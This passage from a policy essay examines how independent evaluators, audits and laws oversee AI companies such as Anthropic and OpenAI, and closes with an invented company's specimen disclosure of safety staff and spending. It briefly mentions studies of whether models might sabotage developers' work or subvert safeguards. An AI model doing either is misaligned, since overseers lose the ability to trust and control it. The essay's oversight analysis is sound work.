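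The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum for one violation is about ten minutes of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. American companies may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, modelling their case on an earlier consumer-protection suit against Meta. California's own suit in November cited 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Such a case could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, perhaps including staffing plans, though a court might keep them sealed.

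### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text contains four safety measures, including independent evaluation. But it doesn't specify how the evaluators should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A company could claim to comply whether it hired one firm to test one model for two weeks or gave a team free access to its offices for a year.

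The accord encourages each company to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company could therefore choose an evaluator, who might test only the model, instead of an auditor, who would normally check whether the company does what it claims to do.

### Tests and audits

An evaluator hired to test one model can find a dangerous ability, but may have only two or three weeks and little say over what becomes public. The evaluator also learns almost nothing about the company. For example, testing OpenAI's models for hacking ability in July would not have revealed that staff had dismissed a security alert in June.

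An audit of a company against its own policy can find that kind of failure. METR has done something similar by reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For a review published in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR's public criticism is good evidence that it could disagree with the company.

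Even so, the May review had limits. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on tests and monitoring data that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

In the public version of a later report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but most readers would have taken it to mean a figure well below two.

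The result of an audit against a company's own policy also depends on how strict that policy is. A company that paused a week later than it had promised would fail, while one that had promised only to consider a pause would pass if its executives had briefly discussed it.

Clear thresholds help, but people can still disagree about whether a company has reached one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She based this on her reading of the policy and of her colleagues' findings. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said the company would soon publish its own view. If the company has the final say on whether it has passed a threshold, the threshold doesn't constrain it much.

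### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's. Evaluators can follow a model through training, read internal documents and ask staff what worries them. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement and said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

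The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work to guard trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions, and by 8 October it seems to have softened its position with some evaluators.

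On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

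These are good terms, but only METR has them. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, started at that level. Anthropic says that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and build a relationship. That may be so, but an evaluator that hopes to move up a level has a reason to please Anthropic.

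Six people are also very few for a company of about 5,300. They have to choose what to examine, and they may need to know a good deal about the company before they can choose well. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why time matters. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six days there, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

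Evaluators may also depend on the companies they examine for money or access. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing a company's goodwill would hurt it less than most evaluators, but it still needs access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings in the Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from future investigations had affected some of their decisions about how to write and redact it. If two well-funded nonprofits feel this pressure, a firm that depends on fees will probably feel it more.

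Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture seems to fail. Its staff may still be honest, but a harsh report could cost the firm much more than its evaluation fee.

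The Accenture agreement also produced a rare figure for spending. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. This is a forecast, not Anthropic's safety budget, and it could include work that Anthropic would have done anyway.

### METR's report on Anthropic's speed

METR was already working on a separate investigation at Anthropic before the embedded team started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. It is mainly about how quickly Anthropic is improving its models, but it also shows that an outsider with deep access can learn a lot, little of which the public may see.

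METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, AI use and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic can evidently show staff numbers to an outsider when it wants to, and letting METR count its safety staff would presumably be easy.

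Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its broadest conclusions and say that material had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and could also speed up other developers, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

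McCandlish's argument is fairly strong, because someone who wants AI to slow down shouldn't want Anthropic to publish a guide to speeding it up. But the redactions also hide some of the evidence readers need to judge an uncertain estimate. METR put recent growth in Anthropic's test scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, while other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The argument also wouldn't justify withholding the total number of safety staff.

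### OpenAI's four pilots

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, that fear would be a serious problem for evaluators, because employees often know which questions to ask.

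On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert controls | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
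| Main limits | No customer data, privileged documents or model architecture | Substantive talks only with approved staff unless OpenAI is told | Selected models and data |
| Publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | Redactions, whose effects Apollo can explain | No public results on models used only internally |

These projects could produce valuable findings. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. But the pilots don't replace an audit. METR's project is narrower than the broad survey it had proposed, and Mowshowitz notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

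The four assessors also do not have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same article, OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's original pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

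Companies have reasons to limit access to internal messages. Slack contains trade secrets and private remarks, and staff may write less freely if outsiders can read their messages. But the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack were partly a failure of communication between teams. An evaluator who sees only finished documents and speaks only with approved employees would have trouble finding another such failure.

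Apollo's terms with OpenAI contain a useful compromise. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which makes OpenAI's silence more informative. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits of its work as essential.

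### What Amodei wants the law to require

Anthropic and OpenAI could decline to renew any of their agreements with evaluators, but a law would be harder to abandon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers also publish regular reports on their overall risk and have independent evaluators review their work.

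Mathur's November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves AI, and a way to slow capabilities development when safety falls behind. Companies would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block internal use as well as public release. Covering internal use would fill a large gap, because many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside companies before they had decided to release anything.

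Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions are against Anthropic's immediate interest. But some of his other proposals would hurt Anthropic less than its rivals, because it already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period of its own. This is a reason for legislators to get advice from elsewhere, though not an objection to the proposals.

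Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop a company from gaming them. An unwilling company could write 100 pages that meet every formal requirement and reveal little. Independent auditors would help if they could fail a report for being uninformative and if the company didn't choose them.

Legislators could make disclosure laws harder to game by also asking for a few numbers. A company could still report a false number, but it would have to be more specific than "extensive team". None of Amodei's five elements, at least as he and the press have summarised them, would require figures on safety staff or spending.

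### A specimen disclosure

Here is how such figures might look for Dogwood, an invented developer. Each figure is an average for the whole year, and Dogwood publishes them six months after the year ends. It gives ranges where it can't count exactly.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Technical staff | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Staff mainly on capabilities | 900–950 | 1,150–1,200 |
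| Staff mainly on severe risks | 60–70 | 90–100 |
| Staff mainly on other safety work | 120–140 | 150–170 |
| Staff whose work serves safety and capabilities equally | 80–120 | 100–150 |
| Part-time safety work by others, in full-time equivalents | 60–120 | 80–160 |
| Research computing power for safety | 5–6% | 7–8% |
| Research computing power for dual-purpose work | 4–6% | 5–7% |
| All computing power used for monitoring | 2–3% | 4–5% |
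| Total safety spending | $250–300 million | $450–500 million |

Every company would have to use the same definitions. "Severe risks" would cover safety work in the narrow sense, and "other safety work" would cover any remaining work that counts as safety in the broad sense. A standards body could publish rulings on hard cases, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. Dual-purpose work has its own rows, so if a company reclassified that work to raise its safety figures, the change would be visible.

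A critic and a press officer could both argue accurately from this table. The critic could point out that Dogwood has about 12 people on capabilities for each person on severe risks, and the press officer could reply that the share of technical staff working on severe risks rose from at most 4.4 per cent to at least 4.5 per cent. Readers could also see that monitoring takes a growing share of computing power, which probably accounts for part of the extra spending.

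An auditor could check the staff figures using a random sample. Suppose Dogwood lists 250 people who it says work mainly on safety. The auditor picks 60 at random, looks at their work records and talks to them and their managers. If only 51 of the 60 meet the definition, the true total is probably between 193 and 232. Dogwood's two safety ranges imply a total of at least 240, so Dogwood would have to correct them. The auditor could sample computing jobs similarly, giving large jobs a greater chance of selection. Someone other than Dogwood should choose the auditor, and the auditor would publish a short opinion listing anything Dogwood didn't let it check.

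None of this would help an attacker, because the table names no teams and describes no filters, tests or weaknesses. Anthropic considers information about computing power commercially sensitive, but the table gives shares instead of amounts, and a yearly average published six months late would hide when a particular training run began. Anthropic has already published a safety share for a single week, about two months afterward, which reveals more about timing than Dogwood's table does.

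A small company could use the same form with wider ranges. Z.ai, which reported ten or more safety staff, might enter "10–20". Filling in the form would take modest work even for the largest developers, since they already have payroll records and logs of their computing jobs. Managers' estimates of part-time work would take the most effort and be the least reliable, so the auditor should check them separately and the company shouldn't add them to the count of full-time staff.

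A company might treat the figures as a target. It could hire 50 inexperienced people, give them safety titles and report a large increase in safety staff. The spending row would make this easier to notice, because 50 junior staff cost far less than 50 senior researchers, but it wouldn't show whether anyone's work was good. To judge that, readers would still need test results, incident reports and embedded evaluators' findings. Dogwood could publish its table without waiting for a law, and so could any of the companies that told Olson her count was too low.
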